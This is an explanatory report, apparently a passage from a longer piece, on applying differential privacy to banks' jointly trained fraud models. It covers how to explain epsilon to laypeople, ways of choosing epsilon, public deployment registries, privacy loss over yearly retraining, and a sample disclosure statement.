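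The largest of these experiments, *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 963 adults in the United States. Participants imagined that their employer had asked whether they felt supported by their manager, and that they wanted to answer "no" but feared retaliation. The company would publish only a noisy count of the "no" answers, and the manager already knew that everyone else would say "yes".

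The researchers tested three ways of explaining the protection at ε = 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4. One was a pair of sentences giving the chance that the manager would conclude the employee had said "no", with and without the employee's answer. Another added a picture of 100 icons to those sentences. The third showed five possible published counts for each choice. The sentences used these numbers:

| ε | Reports out of 100 that suggest a "no" if the employee stays out | The same if the employee answers "no" |
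|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Two true-or-false questions tested whether people understood the risk. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as great for people who read the sentences as for people shown the sample counts, and 7.6 times as great for people who also saw the icons. People who saw the icons also scored higher than a control group whose scenario had no privacy protection and therefore involved no chance, while people shown the sample counts scored lower than that group.

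None of the formats for explaining ε made people more confident that they understood the protection than a standard description without ε did. But the two formats based on odds made people more likely to feel they had enough information to decide.

People became less willing to answer as ε rose, so they were responding to the strength of the protection. But those who saw the sample counts were the most willing to answer and understood the risk least. A bank that chose the most reassuring explanation could therefore choose the one people understood least.

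These results come from one workplace scenario, one noisy count and a sample that was younger and more educated than the population. People who were better with numbers also scored higher. Bank customers also differ from the participants in that they can rarely refuse to have their payments used. The method still carries over to Gaussian noise. For a model with μ = 0.27, the explanation would be that 45 out of 100 possible models suggest a payment was used if it was not, and 55 out of 100 if it was.

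Other researchers have worked on explanations for different readers. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) offers an intuitive text for general readers and a more exact one for specialists, which says that an attacker's belief can change by only a set amount "with high probability". *To share or not to share* (2023) also states risk as frequencies, and examines how much risk laypeople would accept before sharing sensitive text. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) consulted experts on a privacy label for differential privacy, similar to a nutrition label. A supervisor's technical staff could use such a label, but its board would probably find the odds more useful.

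### Four ways to choose ε

Cynthia Dwork says audiences always ask how to choose ε. In Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, she calls the decision to use differential privacy a policy decision, not a technical one. Methods for choosing ε differ mainly in whose interests they consider.

Kulynych and colleagues cite a 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues for the rule of thumb that ε should be between 2 and 10 in machine learning. The range is based on what keeps models useful, so adopting it assumes that a useful model is worth whatever risk comes with it. Nobody has measured how large that risk is for the customers who bear it. The range also doesn't specify whether ε covers one payment or all of a customer's data.

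A bank can instead set a limit on an attacker's success and add just enough noise to enforce it. Suppose it decides that an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% may correctly identify at most 5% of the records used. A single Gaussian release then needs σ = 1.47. If the bank calculated the noise from an (ε, δ) pair with δ = 0.00001, it would conclude that it needed ε = 1.6 and therefore σ = 2.4. The release with σ = 1.47 has an ε of about 2.8 at the same δ and still meets the limit.

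Kulynych and colleagues found that setting the noise directly from a target risk, without first choosing epsilon and delta, reduced the noise needed by up to half. In one test, which fine-tuned a language model to classify sentiment, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points at the same stated risk. The gain comes from measuring the risk more exactly, so a bank that already describes its noise by the full privacy curve would not see it.

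The bank must set the target at a low false-positive rate, because average accuracy can hide a severe leak. If a program prints the customer file once in every 100 runs, an attacker's accuracy in the coin-toss test is still only 50.5%. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that, for some procedures, choosing the noise to limit accuracy to 75% could let an attacker with a 10% false-positive rate identify a share of records 30 percentage points higher than under the standard method. They leave open which target would satisfy data protection law. Customers still bear the risk under any such target, but they and the regulator can see what it is.

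Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, weigh the analyst's need for accuracy against the cost to the people in the data. In their model, including a person's data can multiply the probability of any bad event by at most e^ε. Suppose a customer would face a 1% chance of a $1,000 loss even without being in the data, an expected cost of $10. Being included could add at most $17 to that cost at ε = 1, and about $1 at ε = 0.1. For 200,000 customers, the upper limits are $3.4 million and $210,000. A bank could compare these limits with the value of the frauds it would otherwise miss.

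This method assumes that someone can list the bad events and put a price on them. It works poorly at ε = 10, where the privacy guarantee allows a 1% risk to rise to a near certainty. It also treats the analyst as paying participants for the risk they take, so a bank that uses the calculation without paying its customers leaves them to bear the cost.

Many engineers would plot accuracy against ε and pick the bend in the curve, where further gains become small. In Roth and colleagues' simulation, F1 barely improved beyond ε = 10, which points to a value near 10. The curve doesn't measure what attackers can learn, though, and a Gaussian release with that ε lets an attacker guess correctly 84% of the time. The bend's position can also depend on whether the chart uses an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Banks with less data need a larger ε for the same accuracy, so this method gives the weakest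 protection to people in the smallest datasets. Finding the bend with real payment data also uses some of the privacy budget.

Showing risk next to accuracy does not fully solve this. In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023), participants chose ε after seeing the risk to each person in a dataset. In one task, eight chose values from 3.5 to 4.5. The study suggests they may have been satisfied that most people faced a small risk, although a few faced a large one. European regulators would object because their draft test for anonymity applies to every person in the data.

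For a bank, the best place to start is a limit on attackers' success rate, because that is what data protection authorities ask about. The bank can then measure the model's accuracy with the noise needed to meet that limit and show the supervisor both numbers. If the model is too inaccurate to use, the bank has to argue openly for a looser limit.

### Publishing the parameters

For *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed people who had implemented differential privacy and found no agreement on how to choose ε. The paper proposes a public "Epsilon Registry" in which organisations would disclose ε and their other main choices. The registry would let practitioners learn from one another and let outsiders put pressure on organisations whose protection was weak.

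In 2021 the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines began *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, whose main section includes only projects that publish their parameters and unit of privacy. A fuller registry launched in the autumn of 2025. The software company Oblivious started it, and OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, helped develop it. Harvard SEAS lists Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office among the organisations with entries.

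NIST has proposed hosting the registry. Its draft plan, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025), was open for comment until 5 December 2025, and the group was still revising it in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

Organisations report their own entries in OpenDP's *Deployments Registry*, so a listing does not certify anything. OpenDP sorts the entries into tiers by how much they disclose, and warns that the tiers do not measure quality. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025), 16 practitioners tried a prototype registry with 21 entries. They liked having the details in one place, and some thought it could help them explain differential privacy to legal teams. They also expected organisations to hesitate over the work and the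 risk of making their choices public. Two wanted the full curve of ε and δ instead of a single pair.

The most detailed entries list exact figures published without noise, any privacy loss from tuning, and how the loss builds up over repeated releases, all of which a bank might otherwise leave out. Banks could use the same headings in a confidential filing to a supervisor, even if they do not want a public entry.

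### What yearly retraining adds

Fraud changes, so banks have to retrain their models. A payment that stays in the training data loses some privacy with each retraining. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan describe the strict remedy, which is to set a total privacy budget and stop using the data once the budget is used up.

The μ values of yearly runs combine the same way as those of tuning trials. If each run has ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 (μ = 0.268), μ after k runs is 0.268 × √k. The table assumes the attacker sees every model.

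| Yearly runs that use the payment | μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Best accuracy in the coin-toss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 3.6 | 66% |

A payment's total ε includes only the training runs that use that payment. If the banks drop payments from the training data after five years, no payment's ε goes above 2.4, however long the programme lasts. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on the retention rule. Retraining every month for five years would take 60 runs and raise ε to about 10.

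Some organisations state a period after which the budget resets. The reset changes the accounting but does not erase what earlier models revealed. To keep the five-year total at ε = 1, the banks would need about 1.8 times as much noise in each run, by the approximation of Bu and colleagues. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce accuracy on fraud data.

### A model statement

The statement below is for an imaginary federation modelled on Roth and colleagues' simulation. The accuracy scores are theirs, the privacy figures come from the calculations above, and the audit result is invented.

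> Five banks trained this fraud model together for 100 rounds. Each bank kept its own 200,000 payments and added noise at every training step (DP-SGD with σ = 1 and randomly sampled batches averaging 64 payments). The guarantee protects one payment against the server, the other four banks and anyone who obtains the model. For one training run, a Rényi accountant gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to ε = 1.4 at δ = 10⁻⁸, or to μ = 0.27 in Gaussian differential privacy. An attacker who knows every other payment, and starts with even odds on whether a given payment was used, will guess right at most 55 times in 100. The banks retrain the model every year and remove payments from the training data after five years. Over five runs, ε for one payment reaches 2.4, and the attacker's limit rises to 62 in 100. Customers with many payments have weaker protection. For someone with ten payments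 in every run, ε is 14 for one run and about 43 for five. The banks tuned the model on synthetic data and fixed the feature scaling in advance, so neither step adds to these figures. An outside auditor prepared 1,000 artificial payments for a separate test run and guessed correctly for 550 of them whether the run had used them. This shows that ε is at least 0.1, which is consistent with the claim. On simulated payments, the noise lowered the F1 score from 0.920 to 0.791. If precision and recall fell equally, the model would miss about 209 frauds in every 1,000 instead of 80.

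A supervisor could recalculate every privacy figure in this paragraph from the settings it gives. The audit adds little, because the auditor would have needed about 755 correct guesses to contradict ε = 1. Banks will be most tempted to leave out the sentence about customers with ten payments. Without it, a reader would probably take ε = 1 as a guarantee for each customer, but the ε for a customer with ten payments is 43, which gives almost no protection.
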